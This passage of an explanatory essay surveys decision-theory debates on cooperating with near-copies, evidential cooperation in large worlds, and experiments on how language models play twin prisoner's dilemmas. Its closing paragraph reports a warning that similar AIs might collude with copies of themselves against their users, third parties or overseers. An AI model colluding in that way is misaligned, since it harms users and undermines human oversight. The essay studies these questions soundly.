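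*FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a later forum post, shows that even a small difference in the agents' situations can prevent cooperation. An agent and its exact clone play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one learns that it is the guard and the other that it is the inmate. If both cooperated, the guard would get 4 points and the inmate 3. But under the published formula for FDT, each sets only the output for its own observations, so both defect and get 0 and −1. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, which would let the clones adopt the policy of cooperating in either role. Kollin had already proposed this solution for ideal UCDT agents. It does not help agents who approximate the ideal in different ways, because their policies come from different algorithms.

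Some ways of approximating a theory may also be natural focal points, which agents would converge on without communicating. Kollin replies that such focal points would help UEDT too, by strengthening the correlation, whereas UCDT would require agents to converge on every detail. A powerful agent would also have to give up some accuracy to match a weaker one.

Lukas Finnveden suggested that an agent could reason as if it were the ideal. Every approximation depends on the ideal, so an agent that imagined setting the ideal's output to "cooperate" would expect other agents to become more likely to cooperate. Kollin doubts that this effect is real, and thinks two such agents would defect even if it were. Each would picture itself as the ideal, facing an opponent who cooperates because it wrongly believes that it is the ideal. Each would therefore conclude that it could defect without losing the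 other's cooperation. Kollin offers this analysis tentatively, because it is unclear how to formalise this reasoning.

A commenter on the post objected that Kollin takes the rules for logical nodes (the points in the graph that stand for algorithms) too seriously. People add these nodes to a model to help predict what happens when they decide, and different agents may reasonably draw them differently. On this view, a single node could represent two close approximations, and UCDT would again recommend cooperating.

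This defence is more promising than the others, but it needs a rule for when two algorithms are similar enough to share a node. If they can share one whenever one output is good evidence of the other, FDT hardly differs from UEDT in these cases. A stricter rule might distinguish the theories, but nobody has stated one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out such dependencies as "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. Kollin's argument therefore shows that FDT fails on a natural reading, but a better account of similarity might still avoid this failure.

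### Troll Bridge

UEDT has its own difficulty, which Abram Demski illustrates in *Troll Bridge* with a puzzle based mostly on results by Sam Eisenstat. Crossing a bridge safely is worth 10 to you, and not crossing is worth 0. If you cross for a bad reason, such as faulty logic, a troll will blow up the bridge, which is worth −10. You can prove things about your own reasoning, and you believe whatever you prove.

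Suppose you had a proof that crossing would end in an explosion. You would then cross only if your logic were faulty, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge. So if you can prove that crossing would end in an explosion, it would. Löb's theorem states that if a formal system can prove "if this claim is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the claim. You can therefore prove that crossing would end in an explosion, so you don't cross. This happens however unlikely you think it is that your logic is faulty, and even if you would lose only a millionth of a point in the explosion.

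The problem arises from treating your own action as evidence, so that given that you cross, you infer that your reasoning has failed. Under a counterfactual theory, you can deny that crossing would make your logic faulty, so you can cross. Kollin notes that people think UCDT gives the right answer here, but considers it unclear what to conclude.

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski is more worried about Troll Bridge, which he regards as a real problem for EDT. He still argues that rational counterfactual expectations should equal conditional ones, because a bookmaker could otherwise exploit the difference. He proposes a theory in which the two expectations always agree in real situations but can differ in some hypothetical ones, though he had not yet constructed it. If someone did, it would presumably agree with UEDT about real opponents who resemble you, so Kollin's case for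 cooperating with them could hold even if UEDT were rejected.

### Can one decision theory outperform another?

Kollin does not conclude that UEDT is the correct theory. Each theory is correct by its own standard, because UEDT maximises expected utility calculated with conditional probabilities, while UCDT maximises expected utility calculated with logical counterfactuals. A follower of UCDT could accept the whole argument and still defect. The argument is more awkward for FDT's proponents, who wrote that their agent would cooperate with a close approximation of itself.

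In his other post of September 2022, Kollin objects to how those authors compare FDT with its rivals. He uses a grid from Scott Garrabrant that classifies decision theories along three dimensions. Four of its eight cells matter here.

| Theory | How you evaluate an act | Updateless? | What an agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Counterfactuals | No | A physical thing |
| EDT | Conditional probabilities | No | A physical thing |
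| UCDT (standard FDT) | Counterfactuals | Yes | An algorithm |
| UEDT | Conditional probabilities | Yes | An algorithm |

Functional decision theory (FDT) differs from causal decision theory (CDT) in two respects, but only its view of what counts as the agent matters in the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. An FDT agent cooperates because it counts its twin as another instance of itself. Kollin argues that this is a disagreement about what an agent is, and that it does not show that FDT is a better way of making decisions.

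Kollin illustrates the point with an invented "genetic decision theory", under which you are your genes. Identical twins are then a single agent, so they cooperate and end up richer than two followers of CDT. Nobody would take this as a reason to adopt the theory. In the first post, Kollin points out that the physical view can produce the same result. If a perfect physical copy of you *is* you, even CDT recommends cooperating with it, but it no longer does so if one of your rooms is painted a slightly different colour.

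Commenters replied that the genetic view is false, because real identical twins often make different choices, and someone who treated a twin as themselves would cooperate and be exploited. One commenter suggested testing views of what an agent is by how well they predict behaviour. Kollin agreed that the genetic view is bad, and replied that people should argue about which view is accurate, not which one wins more. This seems right, but the proposed test also supports Kollin's first post. Treating an exact copy as yourself gives accurate predictions, but for a near-copy, accuracy depends on how often its choices match yours, which is a correlation.

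Another commenter proposed letting the theories compete in a simulated world. The winner would depend on which problems the world contained, as Schwarz's Procreation case illustrates. In that case, you are deciding whether to have children, and you know that having them would make you miserable. Your father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might never have existed, so FDT recommends having them. In a world full of such problems, followers of FDT would do badly.

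None of this undermines the comparison in Kollin's first post. UCDT and UEDT are both updateless and treat agents as algorithms, so when they disagree about a near-copy, it is because UCDT uses counterfactuals and UEDT uses conditional probabilities.

### Why near-copies matter for ECL

The gains from ECL come from agents whose values differ from yours. If your values are part of your algorithm, those agents are at best near-copies of you. In Chi and Aldred's toy model, UCDT might then give you some influence over the agents who share your values but none over the rest, in which case you should defect.

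A supporter of FDT could reply that values are an input to the algorithm, not part of it. Agents with different values could then run the same algorithm, and you could set its policy to "cooperate, whatever your values". The chance that a given agent runs it might be tiny, but ECL involves very many agents. If the chance were the same for every agent in the toy model, UCDT would favour cooperating once it exceeded about one in 20,000. With a billion agents in the same proportions, a chance of one in 20 million would be enough. Kollin does not consider this reply in the post, which deals with two players. The reply works only if agents with very different goals use identical shortcuts, and shortcuts that suit one set of goals may not suit another.

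Chi and Aldred included Kollin's point as a caveat in the FAQ. They write that FDT lacks a clear formalisation, so it is uncertain whether the logical connection between copies extends to near-copies. In a footnote, they cite Kollin for the possibility that FDT does not support the broad cooperation its proponents want, and add that those proponents might need to put forward a new decision theory.

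## What this means for AI systems and their designers

Kollin's argument against FDT assumes that two agents have the same ideal theory and approximate it differently. Real AIs might not even share an ideal theory. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin also imagines two developers who each choose basic principles of choice for an AI and release it. The AIs grow more powerful, perhaps modify themselves, and later play a game against each other.

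If the developers chose slightly different principles, or chance events made the AIs diverge, their choices could be too weakly correlated for cooperation, even if both AIs approximate UEDT, the updateless theory that uses conditional probabilities. Kollin does not count this in favour of UCDT, the version that uses logical counterfactuals. If the AIs' principles never came from a common ideal, it is even less clear that one AI's output could determine the other's.

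A rough calculation, which is not Kollin's, shows how strongly the case for cooperating depends on the stakes. Suppose the two AIs have a probability c of ending up with the same ideal, which each then follows 90% of the time, and that their choices are otherwise unrelated. In the earlier model, when two agents shared an ideal, one agent's cooperation raised the other's probability of cooperating by 0.64, so here the increase is 0.64c. Cooperation is then worthwhile in the button game if c is above 78%, and in the million-dollar game if c is above 0.16%.

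Kollin thinks the AIs might well converge as they develop, and writes that "we want the convergence in question to be UEDT". But an AI with little computing power might apply UEDT badly and overlook the correlation, and would then behave much like a causalist. Most real games are also asymmetric, if only because the players value the outcomes slightly differently. Kollin expects this asymmetry to make cooperation harder for approximating agents under both theories.

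### Do agents with different values correlate enough?

The two developers live on the same planet, but ECL needs correlation between agents who have no common history and want different things. DiGiovanni doubts that ECL should guide the actions of humans or early AIs, and thinks it probably shouldn't guide those of superintelligences either. CLR dates the post 26 December 2025, but another critic cites the argument as written in 2023 and published in 2024.

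That critic is Jim Buhler, who wrote the post *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* in June 2023 and now considers DiGiovanni's version better. Buhler accepts ECL in theory, but thinks it should change what you do only if enough of the agents who correlate with you have different values, you can find out what those values are and how common they are, and you know how to serve them. He mainly disputes the second condition.

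Buhler argues that two agents' choices correlate only if they have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence. These three conditions are hard to meet, since even one person may react differently to the same argument depending on their mood or on who presents it. If Alice plays a prisoner's dilemma after lunch, her choice is surely more likely to match that of Alice before lunch than that of a random supporter of ECL from elsewhere in the multiverse. Buhler infers that correlation usually comes from a shared origin, just as two animals that look alike usually have a recent common ancestor. But a shared origin also shapes values, so the agents who correlate with Alice will mostly want what she wants, and the exceptions will be an odd sample whose values she cannot predict. Buhler says that discussions with Kollin strongly influenced the three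 conditions, but that Kollin does not necessarily endorse them.

The lunch example is convincing about individual agents, but there are far more strangers than near-copies. Buhler concedes in a footnote that the gains might still be large if enough agents correlate with you. But if Buhler is right that you have much less influence over agents with other values, the ratio of influences is too low for cooperation to work in Chi and Aldred's toy model, no matter how large the universe is.

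The argument is weaker for AIs on Earth. Two copies of the same language model share nearly everything that shapes their reasoning, but they can still work for users with opposed goals.

Humans need not correlate most with their allies either. Kollin wrote in a forum comment that your voting is evidence that other people vote too, which could have a substantial effect in a large population, but that you might correlate more with people who would vote for the other party. Suppose your decision to vote raises the probability of voting by 0.1 percentage points for each of a million allies and by 0.2 points for each of a million opponents. Your side then gains 1,000 expected votes and the other side gains 2,000. This is a reason to stay at home in an election, but it would be good news in ECL because the larger gain comes from people who disagree with you.

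In their FAQ, *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, Chi and Aldred reply that very different agents can still make the same abstract commitment to serve the combined values of everyone they do ECL with. This works only if such commitments are possible and the agents are in reasonably similar situations when they decide whether to make one. Chi and Aldred mention an argument from unpublished work that agents' options differ so much that ECL is irrelevant, but they are more optimistic.

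DiGiovanni replied in a comment on the FAQ that intending to do something is not the same as making your future self do it. Suppose he later has the chance to do something much better for a broad range of values than for his own. If he does it, he will know that he made the decision then, and that he was not simply maximising those broader values. His choice may be evidence about what others do in the same concrete situation, but not about whether anyone made the abstract commitment.

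DiGiovanni could try to change his own values, for instance by joining communities that have different ones. But he would be wary of making an irreversible change because of such a complicated argument, and the more specific his method, the fewer distant agents would face the same choice. He is not confident about this analysis, and he notes that an idealised agent could adopt new values while committing to drop them if the argument turned out to be confused. An AI able to rewrite its own goals might come closer to this than a human can. The problem of specificity would remain, because someone would have to choose a particular way to build in the commitment.

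### Learning too much about the others

Correlation can also disappear as an agent learns more. Suppose a distant superintelligence has worked out exactly what we do. Helping us then gives it no evidence about whether we help it, because it already knows. Chi and Aldred list this among the reasons agents who do ECL may be able to cooperate with only some of the other agents who do it.

Before a superintelligence learns our choice in the button game, cooperating would earn it $1.28 on average, at a cost of $1, if its cooperation raised our probability of cooperating by 0.64. Once it knows our choice, cooperating earns it nothing, so only an updateless superintelligence would still cooperate.

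An agent that is not updateless would have to consider when to stop learning about other civilisations. In the discussion below the FAQ, Chi suggests that it may be important for AIs to avoid weakening their correlation with other agents before they discover ECL, so designers might tell them about ECL early. Chi adds that there may be no rush if updatelessness works as hoped.

### Reconsidering an early commitment

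An updateless agent relies on its prior, and the prior of a young AI may leave out important possibilities. Macé and colleagues explore this problem with a game of Chicken. Alice and a predictor drive towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. The predictor foresees exactly how Alice will respond and moves first, and Alice sees its move before she chooses. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they both dare and crash.

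The predictor will dare if Alice would swerve on seeing it dare, and she will get −1. If she would dare whatever happens, the predictor will swerve and she will get 0, so an updateless Alice commits to daring.

Then the predictor dares. Alice had thought this impossible, but she now realizes that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare regardless of what she does. If she is closed-minded, she ignores this new possibility and dares as planned. If she is open-minded, she works out what probability she should have given to a crazy predictor at the start, had she thought of one. She then switches to the policy that looks best from that revised prior.

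| Revised prior for a crazy predictor | Value of always daring | Value of swerving if the predictor dares | Open-minded choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.5 | −1 | Dare |
| 10% | −1 | −1 | Either |
| 50% | −5 | −1 | Swerve |

Alice does not update the revised prior on the move she has just seen. In the first row, this means she drives into a crash that she knows is coming. The predictor there must be crazy, because a normal one would have swerved if it had foreseen that she would dare. Alice dares anyway because the policy is better on average across both kinds of predictor.

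In the last row, open-mindedness leaves Alice vulnerable to exploitation. A normal predictor can foresee that she will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, so it dares in order to make her think of them. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no version of updatelessness can both always avoid this kind of exploitation and always follow the policy that looks best from the revised prior. They prefer the second and accept that others will sometimes exploit the agent.

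Macé and colleagues write about commitment races, in which AIs hurry to bind themselves before their rivals do. An AI might face a similar problem with ECL, although they do not discuss it and a commenter on the FAQ doubts that commitment races make much sense for ECL alone. Chi and Aldred suggest that we may need to commit to ECL early, because our acausal influence might decline over time. An AI that committed early would settle on a compromise with the values of distant agents while knowing little about those agents. If an open-minded AI later thought of a kind of agent it had overlooked, it would ask which compromise it should have adopted at the start. Distant agents could not exploit this, since they cannot send it a signal, but someone nearby could by showing it carefully chosen arguments.

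### Which decision theory will AIs adopt?

Kollin, crediting the philosopher Elliott Thornley, distinguishes the questions of which decision theory is rational, which one we should build into AIs, and which one AIs will adopt. The answers may differ. Even if UEDT is rational, a developer might not want an AI that makes sacrifices for distant civilisations, and training might produce a causalist AI whatever the developer wants.

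Today's language models offer some evidence about which decision theory AIs will adopt. They already understand the relevant problems well. DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions, mostly by Oesterheld, about cases such as games against copies of oneself. According to Epoch AI, 407 questions have objectively correct answers and the other 130 test which theory a model favours. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly, compared with 40% for random guessing.

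Models also tend to reject CDT's advice. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a forum post about models from early 2026, reports that they take one box in Newcomb's problem but choose to smoke in the smoking lesion. An evidentialist who accepts the tickle defence would do the same. But when asked which theory is correct, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100, according to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*. This is not the convergence that Kollin hoped for, since Kollin argues that FDT fails between near-copies. A model that names FDT may not follow FDT's published formula, though, so how models play is more informative.

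In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, from 0% to 100%. They ran each setting ten times. When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave the similarity, six of the nine went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and they reached full cooperation at a similarity between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of games at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%.

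The six models cooperated even with players that were not exact copies of them, so they behaved more like followers of UEDT than of UCDT. Their written reasoning supports this reading. It relied mainly on the model's own payoff and, as similarity rose, on the idea that similar reasoners choose alike, and only rarely on the players' joint welfare.

But the models were poor at judging whether the similarity score was relevant, and reacted in much the same way whichever test it supposedly came from. Only the DeepSeek and Gemma models recognised that similarity in random die rolls or coin tosses was irrelevant, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. When Kundu and colleagues let models judge their own similarity to another player from its answers and reasoning, the models gave high scores even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. Someone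 who applied UEDT properly would first ask whether the score was evidence about the other player's choice. Nobody can measure our similarity to distant civilisations, so an AI that overestimates similarity this easily could make large sacrifices for agents who will do nothing in return. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players, and ECL involves a vast number.

Training can also push a model towards CDT. The Kimi post describes an experiment in which researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point and mutual defection earned 0, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1. For each prompt, they sampled 16 responses, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

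If eight of the 16 cooperate, each cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors and scores about −0.07 on average. Each defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though each of the 16 would score 1 if they all cooperated and 0 if they all defected.

After this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved the other way. Before training, Kimi never agreed that it was irrational to cooperate in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma; afterwards, it agreed in 18 of 20 trials. The researchers designed the set-up to produce the effect with few resources. They think commercial models are very unlikely to get training that mirrors it so directly, and that developers might easily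 override the effect. The result still makes Kollin's two-developers case more concrete, because two companies' models could start out similar and end up with different decision theories without either company intending it.

### Should designers make AIs open to ECL?

Designers would have little reason to intervene if all advanced AIs would eventually reach the same conclusions about ECL. Chi and Aldred think the AIs might not, and that some opportunities could close soon. We might build a misaligned AI, the people in charge of an aligned one might not want it to consider ECL, or an AI with good values might reason badly about ECL.

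Their main practical implication, taken from Lukas Finnveden's 2023 post *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, is that we should try hard to ensure that powerful AIs from Earth engage in ECL, whether or not those AIs are aligned. Trying hard would give us evidence that other civilisations try too, and some of them would succeed and benefit our values. A half-hearted attempt would be evidence that other civilisations' attempts are half-hearted too.

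How much is this worth? The FAQ collects three informal estimates:

- Finnveden estimates that ECL makes the case for working on AIs that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times stronger. He does not estimate the total value of such work or compare it with alignment.
- Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, guesses that learning all the answers relevant to ECL would be worth 5–10% as much as learning all the answers relevant to alignment. He arrived at this partly by guessing that building an AI on ECL's recommendations would be 20% as good as building an aligned AI, and 20% as tractable. He later added that both of these figures seemed too low, so the total may be too low as well.
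- Oesterheld estimates that acting on ECL is as valuable for his values as multiplying his resources by 1.5 to 5, along with those of the like-minded agents he has strong acausal influence over.

These figures measure different things, so they cannot be combined. They also came partly from emails and conversation. All three assume enough correlation between agents with different values. Someone who agreed with DiGiovanni would put Finnveden's and Oesterheld's multipliers close to one.

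It is also unclear what designers should do. A commenter on the FAQ thinks decision theory has too many open problems for humans to specify a theory for AIs, and would prefer to make AIs philosophically competent and let them work it out. Chi largely agrees. For AIs that we fail to align, Chi suggests trying to give them goals with diminishing returns, so that they would give up less of what they value by helping others.

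Work on any of this might take effort away from alignment, as Chi and Aldred acknowledge. Chi cites a lack of exciting ideas for what to do as one reason for not working on ECL full time. Another risk, which Kundu and colleagues warn about, is that similar AIs might collude against their users or third parties. An AI that readily cooperates with agents who reason as it does may help distant civilisations, but it may also side with copies of itself against the people who are supposed to oversee them.
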